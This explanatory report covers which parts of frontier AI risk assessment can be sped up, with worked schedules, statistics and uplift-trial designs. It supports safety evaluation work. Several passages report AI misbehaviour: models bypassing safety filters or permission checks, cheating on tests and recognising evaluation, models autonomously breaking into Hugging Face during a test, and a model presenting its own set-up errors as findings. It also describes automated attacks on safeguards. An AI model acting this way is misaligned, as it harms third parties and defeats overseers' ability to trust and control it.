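# Which parts of frontier AI risk assessment cannot be sped up, and how long a review they require

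## What does a frontier AI risk assessment consist of, and what decides how long it takes?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI releases one, its staff test whether the model could help someone do serious harm or do such harm on its own, and outside organisations often test it too. This testing and the judgement people draw from it make up a frontier AI risk assessment. The harms considered are large. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for example, covers a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Assessors look mainly at cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the chance that people lose control of a model.

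More computers speed up some parts of a frontier AI risk assessment, but other parts take weeks regardless of spending. The total time depends on these slow parts and on which steps must wait for others, so this section describes the steps first.

### The parts, roughly in order

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to do harm, what harm they might do, the steps involved, and where such people get stuck today. The developer's staff usually write it with specialists in the field. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives an example in which experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, so the assessment should test whether the model enables them to do it. Developers also set capability thresholds in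 advance. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a weapon, and the higher one is being able to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Government institutes write their own threat models, partly because the details are often too sensitive to share.

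The next step is automated testing, in which the model answers questions or completes tasks without human involvement. Often a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. From these and other results, Anthropic concluded only that the model may cross the lower threshold. Such caution is standard, and OpenAI likewise holds that some of its automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but that a high score does not establish that the model has it.

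A low score is also ambiguous, because the testers may not have gotten the model to show its full ability, a task known as elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, different settings, extra training, software tools around the model, and ways past its safeguards. The testers do this work, ideally in regular contact with the developer's own testers and using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual trained refusals. Nobody can yet tell how close the result comes to the model's full ability, and OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound.

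Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model. They come closest to measuring the help to novices that the threat model describes, but they are expensive enough that assessors often skip them. Anthropic may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier. The Forum suggests that they may work best as a periodic check on the whole field, separate from any one release.

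In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Both developers and government institutes bring in experts for this. The AI Security Institute has them either probe set steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal and see how far the model can take it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, which is a reason not to rely on one expert.

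Agent tests let the model act on its own over many steps. In a common cyber security test, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, so scoring can be automatic. Independent evaluators do some of this work. For example, METR, a non-profit that studies how far AI systems can act alone, tested for Anthropic whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research.

Safeguard tests check whether people who try to get past a model's refusals, filters and monitoring can do so. They tend to come late because they need a nearly finished product. Outsiders are increasingly involved in this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

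The last step is a written judgement and a decision based on it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It would like these documents to develop into safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still describes this as an aspiration.

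These steps do not always happen in this order. The Forum notes that different kinds of test often run in parallel or in repeated rounds. A judgement can also lead to further work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes one such case. The company first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, then ran more evaluations, concluded that it did, and so had to put stronger safeguards in place.

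### What more machines can and cannot shorten

Compute-scalable work is assessment work that finishes sooner when assessors put more computers on it. Calendar-bound work has a minimum duration that extra computers or money do not remove. A simple formula relates the two:

T = S + W/n

Here T is the total time, S is the time for the part that must run in sequence, W is the divisible work in machine-hours, and n is the number of machines. In computer science, this reasoning is called Amdahl's law.

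Suppose the automated tests take 10,000 machine-hours, which is 10 hours on 1,000 machines or 1 hour on 10,000. Suppose also that an eight-week laboratory trial (1,344 hours) cannot start until the tests are done, and that extra machines do not shorten it. Using ten times as many machines then cuts the total from 1,354 hours to 1,345, a saving of less than 1%.

The formula can overstate how much time extra machines save, because it assumes that W can be split into arbitrarily small pieces. Five hundred agent runs of 20 hours each also make 10,000 machine-hours. If each run occupies one machine, the tests take 20 hours on 500 or more machines, so those 20 hours should be counted in S.

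The durations that assessors give fit this picture. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing:

- The lightest is fully automated. The tests take a few days, but the whole process, with quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks.
- The standard tier adds manual elicitation and some red-teaming, and takes one to two weeks.
- The most intensive tier, with full red-teaming and possibly human trials, can take several weeks.

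So even in the lightest tier, perhaps half the time or more goes to checking and writing up. The Frontier Model Forum similarly said that comparisons on automated benchmarks take days, and that a closer look at a specific dangerous skill takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. Both sets of figures predate the models of 2026, and the institute called its tiers an ideal it was still working towards. The figures are therefore better evidence of the ratio between quick and slow work than of how long an assessment takes today.

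### The critical path

S usually consists of several steps, some of which can run in parallel. The longest chain of steps that must run one after another sets the shortest possible total duration. Project planners call this chain the critical path. The schedule below is an invented example with plausible durations. It assumes that the threat model is already written when the assessors get the AI model on day 0.

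| Step | Days | Can start after | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 3 | the model arrives | 3 |
| Elicitation | 7 | automated tests | 10 |
| Agent tests | 10 | elicitation | 20 |
| Expert red-teaming | 14 | elicitation | 24 |
| Safeguard tests | 7 | expert red-teaming | 31 |
| Human uplift trial | 56 | elicitation | 66 |
| Written judgement and decision | 5 | all of the above | 71 |

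The steps add up to 102 days of work, but the assessment takes 71 because several of them overlap. The critical path consists of the automated tests, elicitation, the human trial and the written judgement. Halving the time spent on agent tests would therefore not shorten the assessment, and red-teaming could take five more weeks without delaying it.

If the developer drops the human trial, the total falls to 36 days, and red-teaming and the safeguard tests are then on the critical path. Speeding up one step therefore shortens the review only until another chain of steps becomes the longest.

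The developer could also run the trial early, on a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Anthropic's human testers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, in part because trained refusals would have lowered the scores. Starting early moves the eight weeks to before day 0 but does not shorten them, and someone must then show that the final model does not differ from the checkpoint in ways that matter. As of 2025, the Forum considered the methods for making this comparison unreliable.

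### Five reasons why a step is slow

Physical processes are the clearest example of work that cannot be sped up. A cell culture that needs three days to grow needs three days in every laboratory. Money can shorten the delays before and after growth by paying for quicker deliveries and more incubators, but it cannot make the cells divide faster. Growing a hundred cultures at once produces more data in the same three days.

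The time people need to learn from a model or be affected by it also sets a hard limit on how fast an assessment can go. A novice has to practise a laboratory technique before anyone can measure how well the model taught it, and if a chatbot changes its users' habits over months, measuring the change takes months. Recruiting more participants makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Assessors can choose a shorter task, but it will measure something else. In one exercise in Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered pathogen. The exercise provides evidence about planning, but not about whether anyone could carry out the plan.

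Some steps depend on the result of the previous one. In the AI Security Institute's tiered testing, for example, a surprising result in the quick tests triggers more intensive ones. Each step can still be shortened, and a well-funded developer can risk starting the intensive tests before the quick ones have shown a need for them. But nobody can test a repaired safeguard until engineers have repaired it.

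Money can ease the shortage of specialists more than any other constraint on this list, though slowly. A developer can keep virologists on retainer or train more red-teamers if it starts months ahead, but the supply is close to fixed during a review of a few weeks. The shortage is worst at the highest thresholds. Anthropic's upper threshold for biology concerns work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and the people best placed to judge whether a model has reached that level presumably belong to the same group.

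The remaining cause is that some misbehavior is rare. If a model misbehaves once in ten thousand uses, a short test will probably miss it. Whether testing for such behavior can be sped up depends on the resources each trial takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on any one trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials (n now counts trials, not machines) is (1 − p)^n. Say the assessors run n trials and see none. They want the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that clean record, and by convention they stop at the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

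(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure. With 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. The approximation is good for a few dozen trials or more. At n = 30 it gives 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%.

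Under this rule, showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model getting around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. To show by testing alone that a failure is rarer than 0.01%, assessors need about 30,000 trials without a single instance. If each trial is a one-minute exchange with the model, 1,000 machines finish in half an hour. If each is a day-long agent run, 1,000 machines need 30 days and 30,000 machines need one day. If each is an attempt by a human specialist, 100 specialists making one attempt per working day need 300 working days, which is more than a year.

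One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the assessors need more than one and a half times as many trials to support the same claim. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Thirty thousand runs of near-identical prompts miss the same kinds of failure, so the true bound is looser than 3/n, and assessors cannot tell from the test how much looser.

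## Which parts of an assessment get faster with more computers, and what still holds them up?

Automated benchmarks speed up the most with extra computers because assessors can split them into independent pieces. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and assessors usually repeat each task to reduce the effect of chance on the score.

### A benchmark run, step by step

Mercor, a company that tests AI models, lists its settings in *Benchmarking methodology*. One of the benchmarks, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests web research with 130 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The model attempts each question four times, for 520 runs in total, and each run may take up to 100 steps and three hours. A second model then marks the short written answers.

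All 520 runs can start at once. Suppose a run lasts one hour on average and the longest uses the full three hours. The total work W is then 520 machine-hours, where a "machine" is whatever hardware carries one run at a time. One machine would take almost 22 days. With n machines, the test takes at least W/n, the time required if the work is divided equally, and at least L, the length of the longest run.

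It need not take much longer than that either. If each machine starts a new run as soon as it is free, all the machines stay busy until the last run to finish has begun. That run therefore begins no later than W/n, and it lasts at most L:

max(W/n, L) ≤ T ≤ W/n + L

With 100 machines, the test takes between 5.2 and 8.2 hours. With 520 machines, it takes three hours, and any additional machines would be idle.

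Automatic grading adds little time. If marking an answer takes ten seconds, one machine can mark all 520 answers in about an hour and a half, and ten machines can do it in about nine minutes.

The repeats are there because a model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 8 times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. With enough machines, repeats cost money but no time. They remove only part of the statistical error, though. If a benchmark has m questions and the model attempts each one k times, then

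(standard error)² = (B + V/k)/m

Here B measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and V measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. B contributes to the error because the questions are only a sample of the skill that assessors care about. If a model gets half of 130 questions right, with B = 0.15 and V = 0.10, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points with one attempt per question, 3.7 with four and 3.5 with sixteen. More attempts cannot bring it below 3.4. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions, which people usually have to write and check.

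Repeating a test also doesn't correct for differences in set-up. Epoch AI got an average score of 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs of one benchmark, while others had published different scores. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings and noted that testers often don't report which prompt they used.

### Attack generation and short agent runs

In automated attack generation, one model writes a prompt meant to get past the safeguards of the model under test. A grader scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to write a better prompt. The rounds within an exchange have to run in order, but thousands of exchanges can run at the same time. If assessors want 10,000 exchanges of 20 rounds each, at 30 seconds a round, the total is 1,667 machine-hours, and each exchange takes ten minutes.

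Short agent runs behave like the web-research test, except that each run also needs its own simulated computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports an average of about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The table uses that average for 1,000 hypothetical runs, the longest of which takes two hours, and shows the shortest possible time to finish them all, which is the larger of W/n and L.

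| Test | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, 520 runs | 52 hours | 5.2 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Attack generation, 10,000 exchanges | 167 hours | 17 hours | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Computer use, 1,000 runs | 67 hours | 6.7 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Once every run has its own machine, only a faster model or shorter tasks can make the test finish sooner. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes per task on the same computer-use test, so switching to the newer model roughly halved the time, which extra hardware could not have done. Harder tasks make the runs longer. Tests in which one run takes days are a separate problem.

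Using more machines to finish a test sooner adds little to its cost. Ten machines for 52 hours and 520 machines for an average of one hour both use 520 machine-hours, so the bill is about the same if assessors can return each machine when its work is done. Money limits the size of a test more than its duration, and tests are growing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that bigger security tests use so much computing that they are becoming too expensive to build.

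Containment also takes compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the response, which included closer monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Running a thousand hacking tests in parallel also requires a thousand environments that can each contain the model.

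### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates fast tests from slower work. The fast tests, called scalable evaluations, are automated and measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets an indicator score for each in advance. The slower work, called deep dives, uses expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators to gather further evidence on whether a model that reaches the score has crossed the capability threshold.

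OpenAI split its tests this way because of the pace of releases. When it announced this version of the framework in April 2025, it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the arrangement as tests that take few resources plus rigorous ones done less often. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but between deep dives the company relies on the proxies still tracking the real capability, and running them more often doesn't help if they drift.

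The April 2025 text still appears to be the current version, though probably not for long. Constantin reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version to rate Astra Critical, and on 28 September it said it was working on a framework for its newer safety practices.

### When a request cap sets the duration

The table assumes that the model answers requests as fast as the machines can send them. A developer testing its own model can come close to this by giving the testers enough hardware, but outside assessors often can't. Axios found that they frequently share a single access point to the model with other testers, and that they reach its cap on requests before they can run large evaluations.

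If a test needs R requests and the cap is c requests per minute, the test takes at least R/c minutes, whatever hardware the assessors own. Suppose the developer allows 60 requests a minute and four teams share them equally, so each team gets 15. If an average run in the web-research test makes 60 requests in its hour, or one a minute, 15 runs at a time use a team's whole allowance, and adding a sixteenth machine doesn't speed up the test. The 520 runs make 31,200 requests and take 35 hours, compared with three hours on 520 machines without a cap.

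The other two tests fare worse:

- Attack generation sends 200,000 requests to the model under test, which takes 222 hours. Without the cap, 10,000 machines did it in ten minutes.
- The computer-use runs, at 60 requests each, send 60,000 requests and take 67 hours.

Together the three tests need about 13.5 days of round-the-clock requests. A team that has the model for five days can send 108,000 requests, just over a third of what it planned. It will have to drop tests or run fewer trials, which weakens the bound on how often the model fails.

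More computing would shorten all of this delay. The developer could raise the cap tenfold in an afternoon, and the same work would then take a day and a third. Whether it does so depends on how much computing it is willing to give outsiders and how much it wants from them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to that dependence. This is one former tester's view, but it fits the arithmetic, since the developer chooses the cap.

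Access has changed somewhat since July. In November, OpenAI began a pilot of embedded assessments that could remove the shared access point for the four participating organisations, but only at OpenAI.

### People reading and grading

After the runs finish, someone has to check whether the scores are valid. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. An automatic grader can score a cheating run as a success.

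People also have to deal with ordinary technical problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with filters that screened prompts about cyber security, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who used it had to search the logs and separate out the affected tasks to avoid crediting Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

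Suppose that reading the transcript of one web-research run takes 20 minutes. Reading all 520 would take 173 hours, or more than four working days for five readers, after a test that took three hours. The same five people could read a random tenth in half a day. If they find nothing wrong in those 52 transcripts, they can conclude from the rule of three that no more than about 6% of the runs are spoiled. That may be good enough for an average score. It is much less reassuring about whether the model ever does something dangerous, because a single dangerous run would probably be among the 468 that nobody read.

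Some work is hard to grade automatically. Epoch AI had this problem when it tested models on its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used Epoch AI's standards for its employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%, and that this kind of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

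In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. To mark Astra down for this, a grader has to understand the experiment well enough to see that the failures came from an error in the set-up.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, so slow hand grading found a difference that the faster benchmarks had missed. The tasks are few, come from a single employer, and measure useful office work rather than danger, so we shouldn't expect a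 gap of the same size in a risk assessment. The need for a competent grader probably carries over. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use them as graders.

Hand grading is slower than automatic grading, but it can take only days. Six models doing 11 tasks once each produce 66 pieces of work. If each piece takes two hours to grade, an invented figure, the total is 132 hours, or a little over three working days for five graders. Epoch AI published the November results eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so its graders needed about a week at most for that model, unless Epoch AI had it earlier. Most of the tasks and marking standards were presumably left over from October.

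### Tests that models have outgrown

More computers don't help when a test is too easy. On its release in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cyber security test, and 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI described such results as the limit of what these evaluations can measure. A model slightly better than the test requires and one far better could both get a perfect score, and a thousand more runs would not tell them apart. A high score is also not always a sign of skill. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

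Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty outside cyber security. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

The usual remedy is a harder test, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and building one can be slow and expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber security benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To do this responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 50 would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before any testing. One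 frontier AI company dismissed the problem and suggested letting its model look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet, which would save the assessors money but put other people at considerably more risk.

Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that outgrown tests are less alarming than they seem and that AI can help build new ones faster. A harder test adds no time to the review if it is ready before the model arrives. But if assessors learn only from the first day's results that their test is too easy, building a replacement adds weeks to the review.

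## Why do human uplift trials take months?

In a human uplift trial, assessors have to wait while people learn and work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory, run by Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory, which was a small part of the work on the trial.

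### From design to publication

The team first has to design a task that stands in for a dangerous one without being dangerous itself, and it has to be the right difficulty. If almost everyone succeeds without AI, or almost nobody succeeds with it, the trial can't show a difference. Teams usually find the right difficulty by having a few volunteers try the task, adjusting it and trying again, and each round lasts as long as the task does.

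The team also has to decide what the comparison group may use. Active Site gave that group the internet and blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network. Blocking AI is getting harder because search engines increasingly have it built in. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that participants can also use a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

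An ethics board then has to approve the experiment before anyone takes part. Active Site also needed approval from a biosafety committee, as it explains in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* How long this step takes depends on the boards' schedules, and the team has to go back to them when it changes the protocol. Active Site changed its protocol on the second day, when too few participants were passing the warm-up task to move on to the rest.

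Recruitment takes longer when few people are eligible. Active Site wanted adults in the Boston area who were free for the whole eight weeks and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It aimed for 160 and enrolled 153, mostly undergraduates. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial at Amazon, which involved only planning on paper. Of the more than 7,000 people invited, 527 took part.

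Safety training takes hours or days. Active Site's participants did theirs online and in person, and also took a four-hour course on using AI. Randomisation takes minutes. An independent statistician's program put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. But it assigned everyone in a single batch, so the trial could not start until the last person had signed up and finished training.

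The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. Scorers assessed samples during the same period. Two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples, mixed the two groups' samples together and passed them on in batches, so that the scorers could not tell who had used AI.

The order of steps in the analysis matters more than the computing. The team has to fix its statistical plan before it learns who was in which group, or it could choose the method that gives the result it prefers. Active Site registered its plan during the trial. After the last session, it also lowered the pass mark for one task because the supplies it had handed out made the original mark unrealistic. It did both before looking at who was in which group.

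The last step is a security review. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing Active Site's results before authorising publication. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, a period that covers the analysis, writing and review. A developer that commissioned such a trial could have the main result much sooner, since it is a count of who finished, and would not need to wait for publication to make a decision.

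In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial estimates that it took four people more than a year, so the eight weeks of sessions were less than a sixth of that time. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark. The researcher considers finding talented staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money. Later trials should be quicker because they can reuse the design work, and much of the preparation can happen before the model exists.

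### What the Active Site trial found

Participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the main outcome was whether a person completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

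Results on the individual tasks were somewhat better for AI. AI users had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. AI users also finished that task about six days earlier, and they were ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked across four tasks.

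Because so few people completed the core, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced novices' success or more than doubled it, though a much larger effect is unlikely. The team had not planned this analysis, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

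AI appeared to help novices far more in computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

A two-week trial would also have missed changes in how helpful participants thought AI was. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. However, long trials lose people, and 25 of the 153 participants in this one dropped out or missed too many sessions.

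### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends on how often people succeed without AI and how large a difference the team wants to detect. A standard formula gives the number per group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the expected success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. Setting z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. Setting z₂ = 1.282 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (90% power). With these values, the first factor is about 8.56.

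Based on pilot simulations, Active Site's planners expected 18.8% of people to complete the core without AI and 40.4% to complete it with AI. The part in square brackets is then 0.393 and the squared difference is 0.0467, so n is about 72. The planners calculated n slightly differently and got about 75. They enrolled 76 people in one group and 77 in the other.

In the trial, only 6.6% of participants succeeded without AI. Doubling that rate would bring it to 13.2%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points instead of the 21.6 the planners had assumed. Since the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required sample rises to about 350 people per group, or 700 in all. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at this base rate means a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%.

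Specialists outside the team did not foresee this either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know this work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

The table applies the formula to each set of rates. Its last column uses a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims. The test is again one-sided.

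| Assumed success rates | Without AI | With AI | People per group, 5% false alarms | People per group, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 | 126 |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% | 116 | 201 |
| Observed base rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 | 602 |
| Observed base rate, times 1.4 | 6.6% | 9.2% | 1,788 | 3,107 |

A trial can use fewer people if it measures an outcome that more of them reach, but it still needs about 220 per group to reliably detect a gap like the one in the cell-growing task. Growing cells is also only one part of the skill that the assessors care about.

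### Why a larger trial is not a quicker one

A trial with 700 people would give a more precise result and still take eight weeks if the laboratory had room for everyone. Active Site had limited laboratory space, so it ran a morning and an afternoon shift. If 153 people filled the laboratory, 700 would need either five laboratories at once or five consecutive batches taking 40 weeks in total. The larger trial would cost about $8.7 million at the original cost per person, but the actual total would be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

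Longer days look more promising, because eight-hour sessions would fit the 156 hours into 20 working days, or four weeks. But fewer people would probably finish, since cells wouldn't grow any faster and a failed attempt would still take the same number of days. If halving the calendar time also halved the completion rate without AI, to 3.3%, detecting a doubling would take about 740 people per group, twice as many as before. The Active Site team instead suggests larger pilot studies or longer trials.

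### Two trials with shorter tasks

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure that takes three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had completed it.

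Ten people are too few to measure anything but an enormous effect. Even if AI made no difference, seven successes among the ten would split at least this favourably to AI half the time. A laboratory check of the end product confirmed only three successes with AI and two without. The researchers also let an expert help participants who were stuck, so the results don't measure what novices can do without that help. Most of the internet group completed the task, which suggests it was too easy, whereas Active Site's tasks were too hard.

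Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials should record in detail how people use the AI and where it misleads them, rather than aim for statistical significance. In their preparatory work, for example, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Researchers can make observations like this with few participants and use them to identify useful safeguards. But a developer whose threshold is "significant help" needs to know how much the model helps, and it can't measure that from ten case histories.

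The researchers estimate that even for a trial this small, designing the task, getting ethics approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. They consider it unworkable to repeat this for every new release.

Trials can be much shorter when nobody enters a laboratory, as in the Amazon trial. Its 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, covering four types of weapon. One group worked for one day with AI, and another worked for one day without it. A third group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Experts rated each plan four to six times without knowing whether it involved AI.

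Much of the work therefore moved to the scoring. Participants produced roughly 700 plans, which required at least 2,800 ratings from 67 experts, or about 42 each. If we assume for illustration that a rating takes an hour, each expert would need a full working week, compared with one or two days for a participant. Amazon could shorten the scoring by recruiting more experts, if enough are available.

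The model gave material help with one of the four types of weapon. Amazon changed the model's training and filters and tested it again, and the results no longer exceeded the threshold. The trial found the problem before release, but fixing it and retesting added time to the schedule. The trial measured only planning, not the practical skills that Active Site tested. Nobody carried out a plan, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have happened.

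### When the model changes during the trial

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to the METR essay. The team gave its AI group two of them, GPT-5 on 7 August for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August for the last five. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of access to the best models of that summer, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't learn from it how much any one of their models contributed.

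Some changes to a model are harder to notice. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. One of them, while preparing a cyber security study, found that a model had started to refuse more requests after an update, although its name was the same, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. If such an update reaches some participants before others, which is more likely in a longer trial, the trial no longer compares two well-defined groups.

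*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial. This is easy for a developer testing its own model, but outsiders need the developer to keep the old version running. Fixing the version also means participants may finish the trial on a model the public has already stopped using.

### Do the results come too late?

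Researchers who run human uplift trials largely accept the objection that newer models have already overtaken the ones an eight-week trial describes. Paskov and colleagues report that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, and that rerunning one on a new model requires new participants. One interviewee pointed out that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI.

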